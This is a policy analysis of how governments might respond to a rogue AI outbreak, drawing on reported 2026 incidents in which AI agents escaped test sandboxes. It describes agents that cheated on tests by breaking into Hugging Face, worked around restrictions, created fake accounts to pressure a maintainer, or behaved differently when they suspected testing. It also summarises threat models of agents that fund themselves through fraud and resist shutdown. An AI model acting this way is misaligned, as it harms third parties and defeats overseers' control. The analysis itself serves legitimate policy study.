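# Whether a rogue AI outbreak would lead governments to restrain AI or to build up defensive AI

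## What would count as an outbreak, as restraint and as a buildup?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, visiting websites and writing code, without waiting for a person between steps. A rogue AI outbreak is an event in which such agents run, spread and persist on computers outside anyone's control. No one has publicly confirmed an outbreak. In October 2026, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still classed the full escape of an AI system as a hypothetical case, though perhaps not a distant one.

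Governments could respond to an outbreak with restraint or with a defensive buildup. Restraint means binding or voluntary limits on how fast, or under what conditions, companies and states build and release more capable AI. In a defensive buildup, a government backs an expansion of AI capability and justifies it by the need to counter AI threats. A frightened government might choose either, because escaped agents would seem to give it equally obvious reasons to stop the building of stronger ones and to want a stronger one on its own side.

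Much of the dispute is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to train them, and a company that keeps a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) on its own servers can switch the model off. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and, with enough hardware, run the model, alter it or remove its safety training. A ban on further releases doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so a government's options after an outbreak depend partly on whether the rogue model is open-weight.

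### Escapes, attacks and outbreaks

In a contained escape, an AI agent acts outside its permitted environment, but its operator can still shut it down. For example, OpenAI's agents got out of a test in 2026 and into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face. Their weights never left OpenAI's computers, and the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional observed that somebody could ultimately have shut the agents down.

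According to Sourbut, AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of a test environment. An outbreak requires more than full escape. If a single copy escapes and an engineer finds and deletes it the next morning, it has neither spread nor persisted. An extreme example of an outbreak is the scenario that RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote for a crisis exercise, in which uncontrolled agents proliferate through the world's digital infrastructure and undermine economies and militaries. A few hundred copies running quietly on rented servers would also be an outbreak if nobody could stop them.

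An attack in which people direct the AI is not a rogue AI outbreak, however little the people do. Governments already know how to respond to criminals and spies, whatever tools they use. Croucher's *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI* describes a system, found by Google's threat researchers, that compared popular web software before and after each security patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on that flaw, all without a human in the loop. But the system had an operator, who seemed interested mainly in French websites. Its configuration notes were in Russian, and stolen data was stored on the same server. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts another attack directed by people, in which, by Anthropic's assessment in November 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group had jailbroken the coding agent Claude Code (got it past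 its safety training).

The distinction between a directed attack and an outbreak is less clear when malware no longer needs its author. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a program, discovered at the security firm Cisco Talos, that handles its own command and control, the job of directing an intrusion that a human attacker normally does. Somebody wrote the program for a purpose, so any attack with it starts as a directed one. It would become an outbreak if it kept spreading after its author could no longer call it off. Ordinary computer worms do that too, but a worm repeats fixed instructions, while a capable agent can pick new tools and targets as defenders adapt.

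An outbreak does not have to be an accident. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on AI systems that support themselves, describes agents that buy their own computing power and may keep operating after the person who launched them loses interest or disappears. People might launch them for profit or as an experiment. Hyperdimensional's writer reports having met people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of such agents. An outbreak could also begin as a state's weapon. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that fully autonomous military agents, which plan and carry out cyber operations by themselves, bring a neglected risk of loss of control. In all these cases, the agents count as an outbreak once nobody can stop them. Attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack and whether it was deliberate,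 is a separate question that investigators may be unable to answer in the first days of an outbreak.

Loss of control is a broader term, and its definitions vary. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it for situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* is stricter, requiring that the operator has become unable to prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. A contained escape is arguably a brief loss of control under the first definition but not under the second. An outbreak meets both. Control can also be lost without an outbreak, if an AI deceives its developer while running on the developer's own servers.

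### What an outbreak needs in order to persist

Unlike most software, large AI models are costly to run, and Hyperdimensional treats that cost as the only limit on self-replication that is intrinsic to the technology. Escaped agents have to find computing power, and a large model needs specialized chips, so it can't run on hacked laptops as a computer worm can. The agents then need income to pay for the chips, for example from online freelance work, fraud or blackmail, unless they use stolen passwords to run on someone else's account. They also have to survive attempts to shut them down, chiefly by keeping copies with many hosting companies at once, so that removing one copy leaves the others running.

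*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes an outbreak that begins when a model's weights get out through open release, theft or the agents' own copying. The agents then earn money, buy hardware, multiply and hide from the authorities. METR estimated that they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of the market for business email scams, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to redirect a payment. Its researchers thought the agents could use shell companies to get past identity checks when buying chips, and that a scattered network of hidden computing clusters would be hard to shut down. They found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. They based this conclusion on estimates, before any agent had broken out of a frontier lab's tests and attacked a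 real company.

Two years later, Ben Hayum, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers took up the subject in *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), a summary on a blog that an AI agent writes, the report mainly distinguishes persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both run outside human control, but a persistent agent still pursues a fixed goal, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) described the worry more simply as agents that never stop.

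Hayum, Egan and Withers list seven capabilities of sovereign agents, according to Hermes. An agent that can keep itself hosted and revise its own goals has minimal sovereignty. Expanded sovereignty adds the ability to acquire resources, grow a population of copies, coordinate them, resist shutdown and improve itself. They think sovereign agents are already possible or soon will be.

An outbreak needs hosting, resources, more copies and some resistance to shutdown, but the agents don't have to rewrite their goals or make themselves smarter. One agent that secured its own server and gave itself a new purpose would be minimally sovereign but not yet an outbreak. A thousand copies still working on the task from a forgotten test would be an outbreak even though they weren't sovereign at all, and they might well be the worse problem for a government.

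Nobody knows how large an outbreak could grow. The escapes of 2026 are evidence that agents can break into systems and steal credentials, but not that they can earn enough to keep running for months while people hunt them. According to Hyperdimensional, competition would probably push the pay for honest online work down to subsistence level. Operating independently might be so unprofitable that few agents manage it, but it is also possible that they multiply enormously.

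### What governments might do about it

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that could prompt action against larger risks. Hermes notes that Hayum, Egan and Withers already apply the phrase to the escapes of 2026. A small outbreak would be a much more noticeable warning shot, but it could still lead to almost any kind of action.

Restraint ranges from mild to severe. The mildest measures require developers by law to disclose their safety plans, report incidents or pay for the harm their systems do. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants AI companies held responsible for the conduct of their systems, and the CNAS team wants Congress to make anyone who releases a sovereign agent liable for the damage. Mandatory testing goes further, at least where a failed test can block a release. Under licensing, a developer needs permission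 before it trains or sells a model. Limits on training cap the computing power used to train a model or impose a wait between generations. A pause halts training or release for a time, either by a company's choice or by law. A treaty could apply any of these measures across borders.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in the AI Risk Evaluation Act that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced, and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Legislators who wanted restraint after an outbreak could build on these texts, though mentioning loss of control does not by itself restrict AI.

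A buildup can begin with defensive AI programs, in which a government pays for systems that find and patch software flaws or hunt down hostile agents. The White House moved in this direction in March 2026, when it promised in a cyber strategy to promote agentic AI for both network defense and disruption, Just Security reports. A government can also give its armed forces a mandate, staff and budget to fight rogue agents. The most ambitious form is a national AI project, a large state-funded or state-directed effort to build advanced AI. A government can also relax its rules for developers, by speeding up permits for data centers or granting exemptions from testing and liability, on the argument that the defenders can't wait. This costs less than the other measures and is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in a budget.

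A government that treats AI as a national security threat could still choose either restraint or a buildup. Political scientists use the term securitization for the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures, which include prohibitions. In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, a veteran of nuclear disarmament work calls superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people in every domain) a threat to Britain's sovereignty and security. The danger the commentary describes is a technology that the largest AI companies are trying to build, so restraint is a more natural response than a buildup.

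Restraint and buildup can also happen together. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* combines political measures against the spread of such weapons with defensive AI and with backups that don't depend on digital systems. A government could require private labs to get licenses while ordering a military model from one of them. If only state contractors could get a license, AI development might slow down overall while the leading labs sped up.

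A government might also do neither, treating the outbreak as a big malware cleanup and leaving AI policy unchanged. One of the CNAS proposals, a public-private body modeled on the group that fought the Conficker worm in 2009, would be compatible with that response. Spending on resilience, the capacity to withstand disruption and recover from it, doesn't fit either label. Preparing a hospital to run on paper for a week, for example, is a sensible expense that neither slows AI development nor adds to it. Analysts at RAND argue that resilience becomes more strategically important as AI risks become more severe and more transmissible.

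### Five signs

After an emergency, officials tend to announce every kind of response at once, so their speeches are a poor guide to what governments are doing. The table therefore lists signs that are harder to fake.

| Sign | Points toward restraint | Points toward a buildup |
|---|---|---|
| Which agencies lead | Regulators, safety institutes, diplomats | Military commands, intelligence agencies, a new project office |
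| Where new money goes | Testing, inspection, enforcement | AI models, computing power, cyber forces |
| Whether developers face binding rules | They must pass tests, hold licenses or stay under limits | They receive exemptions, contracts or legal immunity |
| Whether frontier development slows | More capable models arrive later, including the state's own | The pace holds or rises, perhaps in secret |
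| Whether governments treat rivals as partners or enemies | Shared warnings, talks, joint inspection | Accusations, export bans, a race to stay ahead |

The pace of frontier development should get the most weight, because the other signs mainly show who has the means to change it and what they want. It is also the hardest sign to interpret. Development can slow because investors lose confidence or chips run short, and a military model may never be made public. The pace should also be compared with what it would have been without the incident, which nobody can observe.

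A binding rule counts as restraint only if it can delay or stop a more capable model. An order that makes a lab guard its weights and vet its staff is as binding as any license, but a government in an AI race would want it too. For older technologies, the test is whether a rule can delay or stop a new reactor or an experiment on a dangerous pathogen.

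## How did governments and AI companies respond when AI agents escaped their tests?

No government has yet faced a rogue AI outbreak. In 2026, however, several had to respond after AI agents at some of the largest AI companies escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The escapes were contained and did little damage, but they are the best available evidence of how officials respond when AI agents attack real targets that nobody told them to attack.

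### The Hugging Face incident

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. The company reported the attack to the local police before it knew whose agents they were. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It had deliberately reduced their safeguards and ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that software isolates from the rest of a network. The models' task was to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). OpenAI had asked for hacking, but the models chose on their own to target a real company. To cheat on the test, they reached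 the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold related material, broke in and took information that helped them score higher.

Over one weekend the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Booth considered the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and said similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI reported in August that its agents had also accessed a customer's environment at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account at a service OpenAI did not name, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

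OpenAI's August report also made the incident look preventable. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late May the company saw models escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation continue. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, responders traced it to the agents, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems, such as those in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet.

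These details can reassure a government that would rather not slow AI down, because they suggest that one company was careless and that ordinary precautions would have been enough. OpenAI's later explanation is less reassuring. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks. The model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. Better sandboxes would help in either case. But if the cause is the model's tendency to use such strategies, a more capable model with the same tendency will be harder to contain.

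Experts drew opposite lessons from the incident within two days. Nate Soares, a coauthor of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for restraint. He told the Associated Press that the incident was a warning shot against making the models smarter, and that heeding it would probably take global collaboration. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that the abilities that let language models attack also let them analyze threats and build defenses, which is the basic premise of a defensive buildup. He also noted that stories about dangerous models help a company that needs to raise money, because investors take them to mean that the models are powerful.

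OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the incident. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but only those that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to destroy over $1 billion of property. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the incident, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. According to Booth, no law governed the security of models that a company runs only internally.

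### More escapes come to light

Similar incidents had happened before July's. In April Anthropic disclosed that Mythos, a model it had withheld from the public, had gained unauthorized access during internal use. The company found out when the model emailed one of its researchers. The day before OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, it revealed that it had shut down another internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while, and that nobody can patch against everything a creative AI might try.

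By mid-October, Google, Meta and other companies had also said that their models escaped from tests and hacked real organizations, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' own researchers guessed that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. They had to guess because the companies were monitoring their tests poorly.

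Anthropic reported on October 9 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one case Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

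In July, the British government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It found that no harm resulted.

As far as anyone has disclosed, none of these agents went on running in a place where their operators could not reach them.

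### What Washington had already started

The Trump administration initially opposed AI regulation. In January 2025 the president ordered officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and in July the White House published a plan that described AI as a race for global dominance. The administration has since become more cautious, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, but the change began before the Hugging Face incident. The AI model Mythos prompted the change because its skill at finding security flaws alarmed officials, and by early May the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

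In June, Trump signed an executive order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release. Critics doubted that the administration could do this well. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) attributes that doubt to the administration's gutting of agencies, its contradictory impulses on regulation, and its openness to outside interests.

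Even a competent vetting office would probably have missed the escape from a test in July, because the order concerns models that are about to go on sale, and OpenAI mainly blamed a model it kept for its own research. The state disclosure laws had a similar gap, because they applied only to incidents that risked enormous harm.

Another June measure, a memorandum from Trump, pointed toward a buildup. In it, Trump complained that military and intelligence agencies had been too slow to adopt AI, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. He told officials to work with willing companies on protecting frontier models from theft, promised a classified annex within 90 days, and wanted to make sure that no vendor could switch off the military's AI. That last demand fits poorly with the events of the following month, because a company's ability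 to shut down its model keeps an escape contained, though the military would presumably keep its own off switch.

Before the Hugging Face attack became public, the administration had begun one measure that could delay a model's release and another that would speed up the military's adoption of AI.

### The American response after July

The White House first responded by monitoring the incident, Revell (2026) reported on July 23 in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. In August the administration issued a memorandum on cybercrime, but it addressed crimes committed by people using computers.

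The president's main response came at the White House on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page pact called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They also promised to keep their AI from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways, as had happened over the summer.

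Trump called the accord morally binding, but it isn't legally binding. It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but no official can use it to delay a model. Basu summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

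Trump repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centers on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Data centers provide the computing power that trains more capable models, so he was promising both safer AI and faster growth at the same meeting.

Voters may not have wanted this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a week earlier, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away. But the poll doesn't show how much people cared, and respondents could say a slowdown would be good without giving anything up. The companies cared a great deal, and some of their leaders had made political donations to get a hearing. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave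 $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

#### Congress holds a hearing

On September 30 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The subcommittee usually handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026), the witnesses were the heads of METR and Apollo Research, a Georgetown University law professor and an executive from Dragos, which protects industrial control systems.

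The hearing's title presents AI agents as attackers from whom the country needs protection. A different committee might have asked about the conduct of the companies that built them. The choice of witnesses was more balanced, since METR and Apollo study whether models are safe to build and release. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read. His testimony complicates the case for defensive AI, because the companies were already using AI to monitor AI when the 2026 escapes happened.

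#### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. He had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not mean it deals only with superhuman machines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks also have seats, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

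Trump told the force to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations and critical infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

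The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that gave it 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should do about them. The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The members also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers on three kinds of risk: risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and failures of "model control and accountability", the category that covers escaped agents.

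The leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the White House said participants in the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The meeting's most concrete plan was a system through which labs would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Michael, a defense official, was given the job of building it.

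An early-warning system could serve either kind of policy. Regulators need to know about escapes before they can restrict anything, and a military command needs the same information to fight rogue agents. The military use seems more natural because a Pentagon official is building the system and an intelligence chief is in charge, although Ferguson's presence means a regulator is also involved.

#### Ten voluntary practices

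On October 16, NIST (the standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the civilian cyber defense agency) published the federal government's most detailed advice so far on testing AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, for example by planting instructions in a web page, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the agent is not the primary cause. The definition includes actions that don't breach computer security, such as an unauthorized payment. The agencies also have a category for near-misses,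 which they want companies to watch for, as aviation safety officials do.

Much of the agencies' advice is standard good practice. Companies should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections and build ways to stop them quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They should not rely only on other AI systems for monitoring, which directly addresses the habit Painter described. After an incident, they should verify containment before letting agents resume work, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also want senior executives to help decide whether to pause or restart a project.

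The agencies recommend that companies pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. An escaped agent that could do either would no longer depend on its operator's servers, so the operator could not end the escape by shutting them down.

If Congress made these practices compulsory, at least one of them would count as restraint. Requiring a company to prove its containment before resuming a test might delay both the test and the company's next model. While the practices remain voluntary, a company that is behind its rivals can skip this step.

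#### Subpoenas, a letter and more warnings

The Federal Trade Commission has been tougher. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported, as part of an investigation it opened in the summer into possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Companies can't decline a subpoena as they can a voluntary practice, and Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models. But the commission is relying on an old law against unfair and deceptive conduct, which has no provision for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to build.

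Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote a letter asking for both security standards for AI agents and AI tools for defense. Standards could become a form of restraint if they were strict enough, and a buildup starts with defensive tools, so a senator worried about rogue agents can ask for both. The House of Representatives also held a hearing on the subject, which was reported on December 2.

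By then federal security agencies were giving much of their attention to human attackers. On November 30 CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, toolkits that let people carry out cyberattacks with AI agents, according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. CISA found that the toolkits don't change attackers' techniques or the flaws they exploit, but let attackers hit more organizations faster. The next day the FBI's director, Kash Patel, promoted a six-step program to help organizations prepare for intrusions and report them. Neither the alert nor the program was about escaped agents, but a hospital that follows the advice will also be harder for an escaped agent to break into, and a politician asking for cyber defense money can cite both human attackers and escaped agents.

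### Europe and Britain

In autumn 2026, the European Commission had legal powers that no American agency had. Since August 2, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

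The Commission may lack the power to act on the escapes. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the kind of testing in which they happened. Constantin had raised a similar doubt in August, when OpenAI blamed a model that Europe's rules might not cover at all. The American vetting order has the same weakness, because officials in both places wrote rules for AI that reaches customers, and the models that escaped had not yet been released.

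The European Commission, however, wants to know whether two companies broke a law, whereas the US president asked the companies for a promise. If they did break the law, the Commission can keep a product off the market. The difference is partly due to timing. The AI Act's enforcement powers came into force less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so European officials did not have to persuade anyone to pass a law in an emergency.

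Britain's government had itself run one of the tests that went wrong, and its AI Security Institute investigated by replaying the scenario. The institute reported in October that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how they would behave if they did not think they were in a test. Anthropic called the model's conduct in the original test a severe form of dishonesty.

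The institute's research gave policymakers a reason to doubt that clearer instructions would fix the problem, but the institute does not license models. Around the time of the White House accord, The Straits Times reported that Singapore had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Such a convention could eventually include binding limits, though frameworks usually start with general commitments and leave the limits for later.

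### What the companies did

The companies did more than any government to slow their own work, if only briefly. On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it kept frontier training off the live internet. In its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also began to require safety cases, which are written, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use.

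OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. That resembles the fault behind the Hugging Face attack, and here OpenAI caught it before release. The interruption was short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

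OpenAI barely paused its commercial plans. On September 29, two days before the second training pause was due to end, it presented new products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, Basu reports. During the presentation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

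Anthropic first changed how it tests its models. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also gave six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors. These arrangements let outsiders see more of what happens before a release, the stage the laws had not covered, but the assessors can't stop a training run.

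On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Alongside the announcement, he published a legislative plan for pacing AI development. Four months earlier, more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked the government to support such pacing. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

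Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The estimate depends on their model's assumptions, and nobody can check it against events. It is easier to believe because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and its competitors have not agreed to wait.

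Holding back a release may do even less. On November 24 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. If the companies keep such models for their own use, AI development will seem to customers to slow down while the models that escape keep improving.

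### Which measures did the escapes cause?

Several of the many government actions in the months after July were already under way before the escapes or had a different purpose, so a full list can overstate how much the escapes changed policy.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Connection to the escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order on vetting models | June | Came earlier; concern over Mythos led to it |
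| Memorandum on military use of AI | June | Came earlier |
| Memorandum on cybercrime | August | Different target: criminals |
| OpenAI's second pause | September 20 to October 1 | Direct response to a model's internet access |
| White House accord | September 29 | Response to the summer's incidents |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 4 | Partly a response; its mission includes American leadership in AI |
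| Ten voluntary practices | October 16 | Direct response |
| FTC subpoenas | Confirmed in October | Partly a response; they also cover privacy |
| CISA and FBI advisories | November 30 and December 1 | Different target: people who attack with AI |
| Anthropic's training delay | November 30 | No incident prompted it, according to Amodei |
| EU investigations | Planned for December | Response under a law that already existed |

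Some of these judgments are uncertain. The accord came less than two weeks after leading AI executives began calling for a slowdown, so it may have been a response to them as much as to the escapes. Amodei denied that an incident caused Anthropic's delay, but the delay could still have been a response to the year's events as a whole.

The remaining government responses are mostly a pledge, some advice, a task force and several inquiries. No measure that clearly began as a response to the escapes requires an American company to delay a model. The vetting framework is the only American measure aimed at holding back a model before release, and it was a reaction to what Mythos could do, introduced before the public had heard of any attack by escaped agents.

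### The record on the five signs

The escapes were mild, which limits what anyone can infer from them. The companies could turn their agents off, so no government needed a better AI to hunt them down, and the most urgent argument for a defensive buildup never came up. The argument for restraint was also much weaker because the public had no deaths, blackouts or emptied bank accounts to be angry about. Officials were free to act out of habit. An outbreak might override those habits, but the people and offices now in place would still have to handle it, at least in the first weeks.

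In the United States, the officials leading the response come largely from national security. An intelligence chief leads the task force, a Pentagon official is building the reporting system, and the NSA helped write the guidance. NIST and the Federal Trade Commission also have real roles, so the first sign, which agencies lead, only leans toward a buildup of defensive AI. In the EU, a regulator is in charge, which points toward restraint.

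Spending so far is weak evidence of whether governments prefer to restrain AI or build up defensive AI, because pledges, guidance and subpoenas cost little. The Cantwell-Rounds letter shows that defensive AI has support in both parties, but it is a request and doesn't commit any money. On the day of the accord, Trump celebrated investment in data centers, which he had wanted long before any agent escaped.

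The United States adopted almost no binding rules, either to restrain AI or to build up defensive AI. It imposed no new licensing requirements on companies and gave them no legal immunity for joining a national defense effort. The EU comes closer to restraint, because the Commission could restrict a model's access to the market if its lawyers can overcome the research exemption.

The United States barely changed how it treated its rivals. Some experts called in July for talks with China, but Trump said the new task force's purpose was to keep America in the lead, and in November the government tightened its controls on advanced chips for Chinese companies. Neither policy was a reaction to the escapes, but they show that the summer's escapes were not enough to make the United States treat China as a partner.

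The pace of frontier development, the most important sign, slowed for a few weeks at a time, at particular companies, by their own choice. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and the company released a new flagship model within seven weeks of the pause ending. No government ordered any of these delays, and none would have had the power to extend them if the companies had changed their minds.

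## Why would a government treat an outbreak as a security problem?

Governments tend to give an emergency to whoever is already equipped for it. AI agents that break into networks look a lot like hackers, so governments would probably turn first to cyber commands and intelligence agencies in a rogue AI outbreak. The United States moved in this direction even after the much milder escapes of 2026, when Trump put an intelligence chief in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. But an official could just as truthfully call the agents a defective product and leave them to regulators and courts.

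Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, describes how officials win that kind of argument. They argue that an issue becomes a security issue only when somebody presents it as a threat to survival and the right people agree, whether or not the danger is real. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes a spectrum from issues nobody debates, through issues on the political agenda, to issues that a speaker has framed as existential threats. By late 2026, escaped agents were somewhere in the middle. A Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on them and voters had told pollsters they were worried, but the government hadn't suspended any of its normal rules.

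### From a claim to emergency powers

The process starts with a speaker, whom scholars call the securitizing actor. Anyone can try, but a president or an intelligence chief is much more likely to succeed than a computer scientist, because people expect such officials to know about threats. These officials might also be the only people with full information about the outbreak.

The speaker then names something that must survive, called the referent object, and something that endangers it. The referent object is usually the nation, though it can be an economy, a religion or the human species. In an outbreak, the speaker could blame the agents, the company that built them, or a foreign government suspected of releasing them.

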